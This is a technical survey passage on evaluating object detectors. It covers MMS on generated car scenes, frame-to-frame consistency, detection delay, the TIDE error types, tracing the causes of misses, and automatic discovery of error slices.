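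The same researchers then generated more realistic scenes for *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024). Each of the 1,200 scenes had two cars on a road, and the researchers varied the cars' position, angle, type, colour and size as well as the background. They made nine images of each scene to look for failures that persist when details change at random.

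Their score, the Mean Median Score (MMS), is lower for better detectors:

$$\mathrm{MMS} = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}\left(1 - \operatorname*{median}_{j}\,\max_{k}\; p_{ijk}\right)$$

For image $j$, $p_{ijk}$ is the confidence that box $k$ contains a car, counting only boxes whose IoU with the car is at least the $i$-th of $n_t$ thresholds. MMS takes the highest confidence in each image, finds the median over the nine images, subtracts that median from 1 and averages the results over the thresholds. Because MMS uses the median, it hardly changes if a detector fails on four of the nine images. It also doesn't count false positives on the background.

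The table compares five of the ten models they tested. MMS is at an IoU threshold of 0.5, as a percentage.

| Detector | mAP on COCO | AP50 on COCO | MMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1% | 72.0% | 31.5 |
| RT-DETR-x | 54.0% | 72.0% | 17.9 |
| YOLOv8x | 52.8% | 69.9% | 32.6 |
| RT-DETR-l | 52.4% | 70.6% | 17.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.7% | 67.4% | 11.2 |

YOLOv5x6 and RT-DETR-x scored almost the same on COCO but very differently on the generated cars, and Faster R-CNN went from last to first. However, unlike AP, MMS depends on the values of the confidence scores. A detector that found every car with a confidence of 0.685 would also have an MMS of 31.5. Some of the gap may therefore come from YOLOv5x6 giving lower confidence scores, although it also made classification mistakes, such as labelling a partly hidden sports car as a boat.

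Boreiko and colleagues (2024) broke down each detector's results by viewing angle. For SUVs, every model except YOLOv5x was weakest between 80 and 100 degrees, the front and rear views. OneFormer and Mask2Former still detected the SUVs almost perfectly, with average MMS values of 4.1 and 5.2. Both were trained on street scenes filmed from a car, which probably include many vehicles seen from behind. The analysis grouped front and rear views together, so it can't show which was harder.

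Rotating a car also makes it narrower in the image, so even this experiment does not completely separate viewpoint from size and aspect ratio. The image generator may render some angles less realistically than others, because it works from a single photograph and has no 3D model.

The researchers checked whether the results carry over to real images by cutting cars out of photographs and placing one partly in front of another. The effect of occlusion on MMS was similar in the real and generated images, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 for the five detectors in their main analysis and 0.66 for all ten. They tested only side views, so the results for front and rear views remain unconfirmed on real images.

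### Evidence from newer models

Real photographs of unusual poses avoid the problem of generated images. The benchmark *OOD-CV* (2021) has separate test photographs for poses, shapes, textures, surroundings and weather that did not appear in training. *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used an extended version and found no significant difference between convolutional networks and transformers. Knowing which of these families a detector belongs to is therefore little help in predicting how well it will handle new viewpoints.

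Individual models can still differ in how well they handle unfamiliar viewpoints. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested image encoders, which can serve as a detector's backbone, on objects seen from increasingly unfamiliar angles. Most encoders lost accuracy as the angle grew, and TIPS lost the most.

Which of two models does better can depend on how much of the object is hidden. The detector in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) did worse than Faster R-CNN on lightly occluded vehicles but better on heavily occluded ones. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) reports a similar reversal for models that estimate an object's orientation. Its own model was right on 79.8% of unoccluded objects, compared with 76.5% for OriAny.V2. When 60% to 80% of the object was hidden,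 its model scored 63.0% and OriAny.V2 scored 70.6%. OriAny.V2's training data overlapped with the test data, so the comparison is not quite fair.

Small objects also remain difficult for transformer-based detectors. In *Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection* (2025), Deformable DETR had the highest mAP on COCO, 44.5%, but scored 26% on small objects and 59% on large ones. A model with a lower overall mAP did better on large objects, scoring 61.2%.

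### Does the detector keep finding the same object?

In a video, results can be grouped by individual object, with each object seen in many frames. If a detector finds three of four people in every frame, its average recall is the same whether it always misses the same person or misses a different one each time. In the second case, however, the detections of each person appear and disappear as the video plays.

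*Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* measures this with a consistency score. For two consecutive frames $i$ and $j$,

$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \frac{|M_{i,j}| + |M_{j,i}|}{|G_i \cap G_j|}$$

$G_i \cap G_j$ is the set of objects present in both frames. $M_{i,j}$ contains those that the detector finds in frame $i$ but misses in frame $j$, and $M_{j,i}$ contains those it finds in frame $j$ but misses in frame $i$. In the example, the flickering detector's consistency is 50%, because two of the four people switch between found and missed each time. The other detector's consistency is 100%. The calculation requires annotations that track each object from frame to frame, which COCO lacks.

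At a confidence threshold of 0.7, the consistency of four common detectors ranged from 83.2% to 97.1% across a set of tracking videos. At 30 frames per second, the detection of each object appears or disappears on average almost once a second at 97.1% consistency and about five times a second at 83.2%.

Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN were more consistent than RetinaNet and SSD, but they were also more accurate. A detector that finds more objects has fewer chances to lose them, so comparing consistency at equal recall would be fairer. Consistency and mAP can also move in opposite directions, as when brightening the images raised RetinaNet's consistency by 0.4 points and lowered its mAP by 0.7.

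Many of these changes are probably small drops in confidence. *Albireo* (2026) describes how blur, lighting or partial occlusion can lower the detector's confidence in a visible object below the threshold for a single frame. Its program keeps a recently confident detection for up to two frames. Keeping it for five or eight frames reduced accuracy because outdated boxes stayed on the screen.

The same mismatch between accuracy and stability occurs in models that draw road maps from a car's cameras. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025) shows several cases in which the model with the higher mAP was less stable from frame to frame.

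Camera movement complicates such measurements if they compare fixed positions in the image. For a model that labels every pixel in drone footage, *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) found that 30.25% of labels changed between sampled frames, or 26.24% after correcting for camera movement. Tracking each object's identity avoids this problem.

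### How soon does the detector find a new object?

When a pedestrian steps into the road, a car needs to detect them quickly. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, point out that a detector that finds an object in every other frame can have the same mAP as one that finds it only in the second half of the frames where it appears. The first detects the object almost immediately, while the second may take several seconds.

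Delay is the number of frames between an object's appearance and its first detection. A detector could reduce it to zero by covering the image with boxes, so a fair comparison has to limit false positives. *CaTDet* (2018) did this by measuring delay at a fixed precision. But if a detector assigns higher confidence to an object late in the video, it can reach the same precision with a lower confidence threshold. This shortens the measured delay even though the detector's output on the early frames hasn't changed.

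Mao and colleagues instead fix the number of false positives per ground-truth object, using six levels from 0.1 to 3.2. At each level $r$, they compute the mean delay $\bar{D}_r$, counting any delay above 30 frames as 30. Average delay (AD) combines the six values:

$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{r}\frac{1}{\bar{D}_r + 1}} - 1$$

This gives more weight to differences between short delays, so the gap between 0 and 1 frame counts for much more than the gap between 14 and 15.

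The detectors were tested on 120 video clips containing 666 objects, such as cars, dogs and birds. The table pairs each video method with an ordinary detector that processes each frame separately.

| Detector | mAP | Average delay (frames) |
|---|---|---|
| R-FCN | 0.642 | 9.0 |
| FGFA | 0.675 | 10.2 |
| R-FCN, trained for half as long | 0.567 | 11.2 |
| DFF | 0.613 | 11.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.561 | 8.2 |
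| CaTDet | 0.555 | 9.2 |

FGFA combines information from several frames, which raises mAP, but its confidence in a new object builds up gradually. DFF saves computation by fully analysing only one frame in ten, so it can detect new objects late. FGFA also had a longer delay than R-FCN in each of three subsets of the clips and in a second set of videos.

In another test, Mao and colleagues suppressed the first five detections of every object in R-FCN's output. This barely affected mAP, which fell from 0.64 to 0.63, but it raised the average delay from 9.0 to 13.8 frames.

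Delay also depended on object size. Faster R-CNN starts from reference boxes of several sizes. Adding a smaller size barely changed its mAP (from 0.563 to 0.562) but cut average delay from 13.5 to 11.3 frames for objects whose shorter side was less than 40 pixels. Mao and colleagues suggest that this is because objects tend to be smaller in their first few frames.

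## What kinds of mistakes does each detector make?

A detector can fail on a car by drawing too loose a box, labelling the car as a truck, or outputting nothing near it at all. How much each failure matters depends on the use. Bolya and colleagues give the example of tumour detection, where a doctor can correct a tumour's position by hand as long as the detector has found it. A robot that has to grasp an object needs an accurate box.

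The TIDE toolbox sorts every false positive and every miss into one of six types, then estimates how much each type lowers the detector's AP. It needs only the detector's output and the annotations, so it works with any detector design.

### Six types of error

TIDE first matches boxes to objects, normally at an IoU of 0.5. It then measures how much each false positive overlaps the objects in the image. A box with an IoU of at least 0.5 counts as being in the right place, one below 0.1 counts as being on the background, and one in between overlaps an object but fits it badly. Hoiem and colleagues used the same two thresholds in 2012.

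| Type | What happened | How TIDE corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | Changes the box's class |
| Localisation | The box has an IoU of 0.1 to 0.5 with an object of its own class | Replaces the box with the annotator's |
| Both | The box has an IoU of 0.1 to 0.5 with an object of another class | Deletes the box |
| Duplicate | The box fits an object of its own class, but a more confident box already has the match | Deletes the box |
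| Background | The box has an IoU below 0.1 with every object | Deletes the box |
| Complete miss | The object has no match, and no classification or localisation error accounts for it | Removes the object from the total |

When TIDE corrects a classification or localisation error, it turns a false positive into a true positive, which can also remove a miss. If the corrected box duplicates another one, TIDE deletes the one with the lower confidence score. It also deletes boxes that have both errors, because there is no way to determine which object they were meant for.

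A single predicted box can fit two error types. For example, a box labelled "dog" that overlaps a dog loosely and a cat closely is both a localisation error for the dog and a classification error for the cat. TIDE counts it as a localisation error. Bolya and colleagues admit that this choice is largely arbitrary, but such ties affect only about 0.8% of Mask R-CNN's boxes on COCO.

### How much does each type cost?

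Counting the errors is not enough, because a confident false positive lowers AP more than an unconfident one. TIDE instead corrects all the errors of one type, recomputes AP, and uses the gain as that type's weight:

$$\Delta \mathrm{AP}_o = \mathrm{AP}_o - \mathrm{AP}$$

Here $\mathrm{AP}_o$ is the AP after TIDE corrects only the errors of type $o$ in the detector's original output.

In the earlier example with four cars, the five detections were correct, wrong, correct, correct and wrong, and AP was 0.625. Suppose the second box is on an empty stretch of road and the fifth is a loose box on the fourth car, with an IoU of 0.4. Deleting the second box raises AP to 0.75, so background errors have a weight of 12.5 points. Replacing the fifth box with the annotator's box raises AP to 0.85, so localisation errors have a weight of 22.5 points.

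If the detector made the same two mistakes but the wrong boxes swapped places in the confidence ranking, the background error would not lower average precision, because it would come after every correct detection. The localisation error would lower it by 37.5 points.

A weight therefore combines how common an error is with how much each instance lowers the score. For this reason, *TIDE: what it answers, and what it doesn't*, a documentation page for the evaluation library vernier, recommends reading the weights together with plain counts. It also warns that a few images can dominate the weights on a small test set, and suggests treating results from fewer than about 500 images as only a rough guide.

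Complete misses are awkward to correct because there is no box to change. Bolya and colleagues considered adding a correct box for each one, but they would have had to choose its confidence. A confidence of 1 exaggerated the effect of complete misses on the score. With the lowest possible confidence, the measured effect depended on how many unconfident boxes the detector output, and it differed greatly between Mask R-CNN and RetinaNet, even though removing the missed objects had nearly the same effect on both. TIDE therefore removes the missed objects from the total, which amounts to assuming that the detector would have been as precise on them as on the rest.

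### Why the order of corrections matters

The six weights add up to less than the gap between the detector's AP and 100%. On COCO, Mask R-CNN had an AP50 of 61.7% and its weights totaled 22.0 points, which leaves more than 16 points of the gap unexplained. Correcting all six error types together raises AP to 100%, but part of that gain appears only when several types are corrected at once.

COCO's analysis tool corrects one error type after another, keeping each correction in place for the next step so that the numbers add up. This gives too much weight to whichever type it corrects last.

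For example, suppose a detector finds 50 of 100 cars and outputs nothing near the other 50. It also outputs 50 boxes on background. In the ranking, background boxes and correct boxes alternate, starting with a background box. Precision is 0.5 at every correct detection and recall ends at 0.5, so AP is 0.25.

| Order of correction | Gain from background errors | Gain from complete misses |
|---|---|---|
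| Background errors first | 25 points | 50 points |
| Complete misses first | 50 points | 25 points |
| Each on its own, as in TIDE | 25 points | 25 points |

In this example, AP is precision times recall, and each correction doubles one of them. Whichever correction is made first raises AP from 0.25 to 0.5, and the other raises it to 1.

Bolya and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Mask R-CNN's real output. COCO's tool corrects background errors second to last, and in that order background errors appeared to be a major cause of lost AP. When they swapped the positions of background and classification errors in the sequence, without changing the detector's boxes, background errors accounted for much less of the lost AP and every other error type accounted for more.

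Borji (2020), in *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, also criticised the COCO tool for misjudging how much each error contributes, but likewise corrected errors in sequence. Borji concluded that the largest source of error was boxes on the background or on objects of another class. For FCOS on PASCAL VOC, deleting these boxes seemed to raise the score from 47.9% to 76.3%. Correcting loose boxes then raised it to 85.0%, deleting duplicates to 90.3%, and adding the missed objects to 100%.

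Most of that first jump probably comes from a change of IoU threshold. The starting score is an average over ten thresholds, while the error analysis uses 0.5 alone. Deleting boxes can't raise recall, and FCOS's recall averaged over the ten thresholds was 59.5%, so its AP averaged over those thresholds could not have reached 76.3%. FCOS had an AP50 of 71.0% before any correction, so deleting those boxes added only about 5 points. The largest gain is then the 9.7 points from the last step, adding missed objects.

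### Similar scores, different errors

TIDE can show what changed in a detector even when its score barely changed. Bolya and colleagues compared Mask R-CNN with a version that adds mask scoring, which predicts how well each outline fits its object and adjusts the confidence accordingly. The comparison evaluated object outlines, which Mask R-CNN draws as well as boxes.

| Model | AP50 | Classification | Localisation | Background | Complete misses |
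|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 58.1% | 3.1 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| With mask scoring | 58.3% | 3.6 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 7.8 |

With mask scoring, localisation errors lowered average precision by 1.5 points less, because badly fitting outlines moved down the ranking. But ranking by fit made confidence a worse guide to whether the class was right or an object was there, so classification and background errors lowered average precision more. AP50 rose by only 0.2 points overall, so neither change is visible from that figure alone.

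The improvement matters more for COCO's mAP, which includes stricter thresholds. In Mask R-CNN's box output, the weight of localisation errors rose from 6.2 points at an IoU threshold of 0.5 to 18.1 at 0.7 and 55.1 at 0.9. The weight of classification errors fell from 3.3 to 0.2 over the same range. Two detectors' error weights are therefore comparable only if both analyses use the same threshold.

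In Borji's bounding-box results on PASCAL VOC, Mask R-CNN and CenterNet had similar mAPs (47.3% and 47.8%), but the last step, adding missed objects, raised mAP by 20.3 points for Mask R-CNN and 7.4 for CenterNet. No false positives remain by that stage, so AP equals recall, and the gain is the share of objects, averaged over classes, that had no usable box. CenterNet's smaller share may partly reflect how many low-confidence boxes it outputs.

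These detectors are all several years old, but researchers still use TIDE on newer ones. *Bridging Object Detection and Segmentation with Polygon Detection Transformers* (2026) compares two transformer models, Poly-DETR, which draws each object as a polygon, and Mask-DETR, which marks its pixels. Poly-DETR had lower weights for classification errors (1.8 versus 2.5) and complete misses (4.2 versus 4.8), but a higher weight for localisation errors (9.1 versus 7.9).

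The paper warns against reading the localisation weight as a direct measure of how well the outlines fit. If one model outlines a distant car badly and another doesn't detect it, the first error counts as localisation and the second as a complete miss. A model's localisation weight can therefore increase because it detects more objects.

### Which part of the detector failed?

TIDE classifies a miss by the boxes that the detector finally outputs. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, looked inside the detector to find the component that lost the object. They studied Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, which both work in four steps:

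1. They propose regions that may contain an object. Faster R-CNN uses a small network to select 1,000 regions, while RetinaNet keeps every box in a dense grid, about 163,000 for a 640 × 480 image.
2. A component called the regressor adjusts the edges of each region to fit the object more tightly.
3. A classifier scores each region for every class and for "background".
4. Non-maximum suppression deletes any box that overlaps a more confident box of the same class too much, to avoid duplicates.

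Miller and colleagues traced each missed object back through these steps. They first checked whether any adjusted box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object. If none did, they checked whether any original proposal had met that threshold. If one had, they attributed the miss to the regressor, which had worsened the proposal's fit. Otherwise, they attributed it to the proposal step.

If an adjusted box did fit, they looked at its scores. If the correct class scored at least 0.3, the detector had found the object but then deleted the box in favour of one that fit worse. They attribute this to the classifier, because it gave the worse box a higher score. If only a wrong class reached 0.3, the classifier had confused two classes. If no class did, it had classified the object as background.

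On COCO, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet 32.7%. The table divides those misses by cause.

| Cause of the miss | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No proposal fitted the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| The regressor spoiled a good proposal | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| The classifier took the object for background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| The classifier confused it with another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
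| A worse, more confident box replaced a good one | 7.1% | 6.6% |

Multiplying these shares by the miss rates shows where each detector loses objects. RetinaNet mistook about 25% of all objects in the dataset for background, compared with 17% for Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN lost about 6% at the proposal step and RetinaNet only 2%. This fits their designs, since Faster R-CNN discards most of the background before its classifier runs, while RetinaNet's classifier has to reject it all.

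Using a confidence threshold of 0.3 for both detectors may explain some of the difference. Oksuz and colleagues found that RetinaNet's best thresholds were generally lower than Faster R-CNN's, so RetinaNet may have located some of these "background" objects with a confidence just below 0.3.

The two detectors look much more alike under TIDE's error types. Complete misses made up 47.2% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 51.9% of RetinaNet's, and loose boxes, with or without a wrong class, made up 41.6% and 39.5%. The types can also lead to the wrong fix. Most of the misses that TIDE attributes to localisation came from the classifier, so a better regressor would not have prevented them. For example, a loose box could suppress an accurate one because it had a higher confidence.

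Changing the backbone hardly affected why Faster R-CNN missed objects. With three different backbones, it classified the object as background in 58.2%, 59.0% and 58.9% of its misses on COCO.

The images affected the kinds of mistakes more than the choice of detector did. In one dataset, a person rotated books, bottles and cups in front of a robot, producing many unusual viewpoints. Confusion with another class became the main cause of misses for both detectors. Its share of misses was 44 percentage points higher than on COCO for Faster R-CNN and 55 points higher for RetinaNet. In another dataset, robots searched underground for objects such as backpacks and helmets. There, Faster R-CNN mistook the object for background in 82.8% of its misses, and RetinaNet did so in 94.6%. An analysis on COCO may therefore be a poor guide to why a detector will fail on other images.

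Averages over a dataset can also hide differences between the detectors on particular classes. *Why Object Detectors Fail*, a follow-up by Miller, Goode and colleagues covering five datasets, found that when Faster R-CNN missed a sheep in COCO, it had usually confused the sheep with another class, whereas RetinaNet had usually mistaken it for background. Proposal failures mostly affected small objects, and confusion between classes was more common for large ones, possibly because a large box often contains parts of other objects.

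This kind of tracing requires access to the detector's intermediate boxes and scores, not just its output. Miller and colleagues designed the categories for detectors that start from a fixed grid of boxes and left transformer-based detectors to future work.

### Same errors, different objects

Two detectors can make the same kinds of mistakes on different objects. Detectors A and B each miss 30 of 100 cars and output no wrong boxes. TIDE classifies all 30 as complete misses for both detectors and gives them a weight of 30 points. Their error profiles are therefore identical, although A mostly misses cars seen from the side and B mostly misses cars seen from the front.

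Bolya and colleagues found that two detectors, Hybrid Task Cascade and TridentNet, had the same classification and localisation error weights on COCO. When they corrected errors only on objects of a given size, they found that TridentNet was better at classifying and locating medium-sized objects, and Hybrid Task Cascade was better with large ones. They checked size because TridentNet's design treats different sizes separately. Without such a clue, an analyst can compare the error types object by object.

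Theodoridis and colleagues do this in Differences in Detection. For each object that a detector missed, they search the detector's wrong boxes, most confident first, for one that would match the object if corrected. They assign that box's error type to the object, or count the object as a complete miss if no such box exists. They also add a rule for boxes with both a wrong class and a loose fit, which TIDE only deletes. For objects that both detectors missed, they cross-tabulate the two error types.

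Adding "found" as a category puts every object into one table. Suppose detectors G and H each find 70 of 100 cars. Each also draws a loose box on 12, gives 6 the wrong class and misses 12 completely. The rows show G's results and the columns H's:

| | H: found | H: loose box | H: wrong class | H: complete miss | Total for G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G: found | 55 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 70 |
| G: loose box | 9 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
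| G: wrong class | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| G: complete miss | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| Total for H | 70 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 100 |

Separate error counts would show only the totals, which are the same for both detectors. If the correct boxes and each type of error also come in the same order of confidence, AP and all six TIDE weights are equal too. If G were compared with an exact copy of itself, all 100 cars would be on the diagonal of the table.

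Each detector finds 15 cars that the other does not, and the table shows how the other one failed on them. H finds 9 of the 12 cars on which G's box is too loose, so most of those failures are specific to G. Some may be borderline cases, which the analyst can check by looking at the overlaps. H also completely misses 7 of the 12 cars that G completely misses. Those 7 may be tiny or almost hidden, and switching from G to H would not help with them.

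The table is also useful for testing a change to one detector. If a new training method is meant to produce tighter boxes, many objects should move from "loose box" to "found". Theodoridis and colleagues suggest this check because each entry refers to particular annotated objects. Like the four sets, the table leaves out background boxes and duplicates.

If both detectors' intermediate results are available, one could instead group the mistakes by the causes that Miller and colleagues identified. Suppose Faster R-CNN never proposes a region for a distant car, while RetinaNet locates it but gives it a confidence of only 0.25. Both miss the car at a confidence threshold of 0.3, but if the threshold were lowered to 0.2, RetinaNet would detect it and Faster R-CNN would still miss it.

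## How can unlabelled groups of failures be found?

Splitting results by a property such as viewpoint or size only works if someone has thought of the property and labelled it. Many weaknesses are more specific. A car detector might fail at airports or on cars with an open bonnet, which ordinary datasets don't label. Slice discovery methods search for such groups automatically. A slice is a group of objects or images with a common property, and an error slice is one on which the detector does much worse than average.

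Some methods cluster failures that look alike, then identify what the failures in each cluster have in common. Others tag every object, then search for combinations of tags with high error.

### Clustering failures that look alike

Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *VISLIX*, present a program that clusters a detector's errors using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, and similar images tend to get similar numbers. The program works as follows:

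1. It crops each missed object and each false positive from its image, then makes a second crop twice the size to include the surroundings.
2. It converts both crops into embeddings with a pretrained network, BLIP-2, and joins the two lists.
3. It compresses the joined list to ten numbers and looks for places where many errors lie close together. Isolated errors stay outside the clusters.
4. It adds the correct detections that lie close to each cluster, which lets it estimate precision and recall there.
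5. A vision-language model, LLaVA, answers questions about the crops, such as what is blocking the object. GPT-3.5 can ask up to ten more questions, and then summarises the likely cause of the errors in each cluster.

The larger crop can explain an otherwise puzzling error. One false positive was a box around three barrels, and only the surroundings showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar.

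Yan, Xuan and colleagues trained four detectors on PASCAL VOC images, each for a single class:

| Detector | AP | Misses | False positives | Slices found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 86.7% | 64 | 165 | 7 |
| Car | 75.6% | 209 | 186 | 13 |
| Person | 75.4% | 808 | 2,066 | 24 |
| Chair | 47.8% | 530 | 481 | 15 |

Six machine learning practitioners who had worked on driver assistance then examined the slices. One car slice came from airports, where the detector mistook trucks and aeroplanes for cars. Another contained motorcycles and had a precision of 0.12. Two others mostly showed cars at exhibitions, often with the bonnet open. Some of the apparent errors were cars that the annotators had not labelled.

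The clustering algorithm also missed a slice containing people with horses, where the person detector's precision was 0.32. One expert noticed it as a dense patch on the program's map of errors.

The written explanations were less reliable than the clusters. The experts agreed with 65% of the explanations and disagreed with 14%. For one slice of very small chair detections, the explanation gave objects such as fabric, spheres and wigs as the cause and did not mention size.

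The precision and recall of a slice can also be misleading. One expert searched for errors involving cars in snow and got a slice with five false positives and eight misses, a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27. Those figures imply only three correct detections. Because the program starts from errors and adds only the correct detections that closely resemble them, it may leave out cars in snow that the detector found easily. Measuring recall in snow would require collecting all the cars in snow, whether or not the detector found them.

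### Balancing error against similarity

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, search directly for a group that has both high error and high similarity. They link each image to the ten others with the most similar embeddings, and define the compactness of a slice $S$ as

$$\mathrm{MC}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j \in S} q_{ij}$$

where $q_{ij}$ is 1 if image $j$ is among the ten nearest neighbours of image $i$, and 0 otherwise. Compactness is therefore the average number of an image's ten nearest neighbours that are also in the slice.

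Their method, MCSD, gives each of the $n$ images a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and chooses the weights to solve

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{i} w_i\, l_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\, q_{ij} \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n$$

Here $l_i$ is the model's loss on image $i$, which is higher for worse output. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much similarity counts, and $\alpha$ limits the slice to 1% or 5% of the images, depending on the size of the dataset. The images with the highest weights form the slice. To find another slice, the analyst removes these images and runs the method again.

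Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on the detector YOLOv7 with BDD100K, a large set of driving scenes. AP for pedestrians was 71.4% overall but 53.8% in the slice MCSD found, and AP for traffic lights was 69.2% overall but 57.3% in its slice. All the images they sampled from the two slices were taken at night, whereas the images with the highest loss had no obvious common pattern.

An older method, Spotlight, selects the images closest to a chosen point among the embeddings. It found a traffic-light slice with an even lower AP, 46.3%, but a compactness of 2.61, compared with 4.78 for MCSD. MCSD has an advantage in this comparison because it maximises compactness, so 886 image-classification tests with known error slices provide better evidence. Depending on the type of slice, 47% to 61% of MCSD's ten top-ranked images belonged to the known slice, compared with 36% to 53% for the next best method.

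The driving test seems to have used whole images as samples. This works for darkness, which affects a whole scene, but a single image can contain one pedestrian in plain view and another behind a parked van. Separating the two pedestrians would require an embedding for each object, as in VISLIX.

### Tagging objects and searching the combinations

Clusters need an explanation afterwards, and it may be wrong. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, start with readable descriptions instead:

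1. A GPT model proposes attributes of the object, the background and the image as a whole, such as colour, clutter and sharpness. It compares pairs of images from the dataset to see what varies, and also suggests conditions that are likely to cause errors, such as occlusion.
2. It writes a fixed list of tags for each attribute, for example "high", "medium" and "low" for clutter.
3. It goes through the dataset and assigns one tag for each attribute.
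4. A search program forms combinations of tags, such as "dark, occluded, cluttered background", and computes the model's average performance on each. For detectors, this is the average IoU.
5. The program drops combinations with fewer than ten members, and those on which the model does better than on a broader slice that contains them.

The number of combinations grows quickly. With 40 attributes and three possible tags for each, there are 266,760 ways to combine three tags. The program saves time by building up from smaller combinations. If fewer than ten objects are both dark and occluded, adding a third tag can't increase that number, so the program skips every combination that contains those two tags. For combinations of four tags, this was about 510 times as fast as checking them all.

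The slices can help improve a detector. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the detector RTMDet-X on 500 extra images of street scenes. When they chose images that matched the slices where it performed worst, mAP rose from 65.1% to 68.3%. When they chose images at random, mAP rose only to 65.5%.

### Do four detectors fail on the same slices?

Chen and colleagues also compared the error slices of four detectors on cars and pedestrians in KITTI. They trained YOLOv8 on the first 5,000 KITTI images and used COCO-pretrained versions of the other three. They searched for slices in the remaining 2,481 images, using combinations of three tags. A slice counted as an error slice if its average IoU was at least 0.2 below the detector's overall average.

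| Detector | Training data | Error slices |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | KITTI | 4,808 |
| RTMDet-X | COCO | 2,918 |
| ViTDet-L | COCO | 2,258 |
| CO-DINO | COCO | 2,014 |

These counts do not rank the detectors by quality, because each detector has its own threshold. A detector that is mediocre everywhere could have no error slices.

Chen and colleagues then listed the 10% of slices with the lowest average IoU for each detector. The lists overlapped by 86% on average. The same comparison gave 73% for four sizes of one model that estimates people's poses, and 31% for three image classifiers. They conclude that the detectors have similar failure patterns, probably because some conditions are inherently difficult.

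The overlap is far above the 10% that random lists would give. Shared training images can't fully explain it, because YOLOv8 was trained on a different dataset. If 86% is the average over the six pairs of detectors, the three pairs that include YOLOv8 must average at least 72%, even if the other three overlap completely.

However, the slices overlap, so thousands of them don't represent thousands of separate problems. If each object has 40 tags, it belongs to 9,880 combinations of three tags, so a few dozen very difficult objects can lower the scores on many slices. Chen and colleagues saw a related effect when they fine-tuned an image classifier on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears. Its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 87.5% on that slice and from 84.0% to 86.2% on slices that shared one of the tags.

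Slice averages also do not record which objects each detector found. Suppose a slice contains 20 small, partly hidden cars. One detector finds eight of them and the other finds eight different ones, all with equally good boxes. The slice could rank near the bottom for both detectors, although they disagree on 16 of the cars. Coarse tags make it more likely that averages will hide such disagreements. If the tags left out viewpoint, detectors A and B could have nearly identical lists of weak slices.

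The 86% figure is therefore compatible with the simulated-town experiment, in which most pairs of detectors had more unshared errors than shared ones. It is good evidence that detectors struggle under the same conditions, but weak evidence that they miss the same objects. Pepik and colleagues likewise found that three networks used in R-CNN were weak on the same groups of objects but still complemented one another. Chen and colleagues did not report kappa within each slice of KITTI, but computing it would test whether the detectors miss the same objects there.

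### Proposing hypotheses and testing them

Some failures are hard to express as a list of tags. "Bicycle" and "occluded" don't indicate that a person is in front of the bicycle, and no simple tag describes a rubbish skip that looks like a truck. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, therefore write each possible failure as a phrase and test it:

1. A large language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, lists reasons why a detector might fail at the task, such as a bicycle lying on the ground.
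2. A vision-language model describes regions in a sample of the images, and the language model turns recurring features into more hypotheses.
3. A smaller vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, checks each object or false positive against each hypothesis and answers yes or no. The method converts the strengths of the two possible answers, $z_{yes}$ and $z_{no}$, into a matching score between 0 and 1:

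$$c = \frac{e^{z_{yes}}}{e^{z_{yes}} + e^{z_{no}}}$$

4. Among the regions that score above 0.5, the method checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. If they do, it keeps the hypothesis.

The last step is meant to remove hypotheses that the vision-language model matched to the wrong regions. The method sorts the regions by score, slides a window along the list, fits a straight line in each window and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2. Because one steep window is enough, a hypothesis can easily pass by chance if the windows are small. For example, if five regions have scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 and only the last is an error, the slope is 20. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation, which uses more of the data and worked about as well.

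The GESD benchmark evaluates such methods using about 12,000 images from COCO, KITTI and a collection of faces. It pools the errors of several models. Three researchers defined 21 error slices for detection, ranging from 12 open suitcases to 2,449 red traffic signs. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to slices.

The main score is precision@10, the share of a method's ten top-ranked picks for a slice that belong to that slice. FACTS, in the last row, is a clustering method that Zhang and colleagues adapted from image classification to detection.

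| Method | Precision@5 | Precision@10 | Precision@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| HiBug2, with the same language model | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| FACTS, adapted | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

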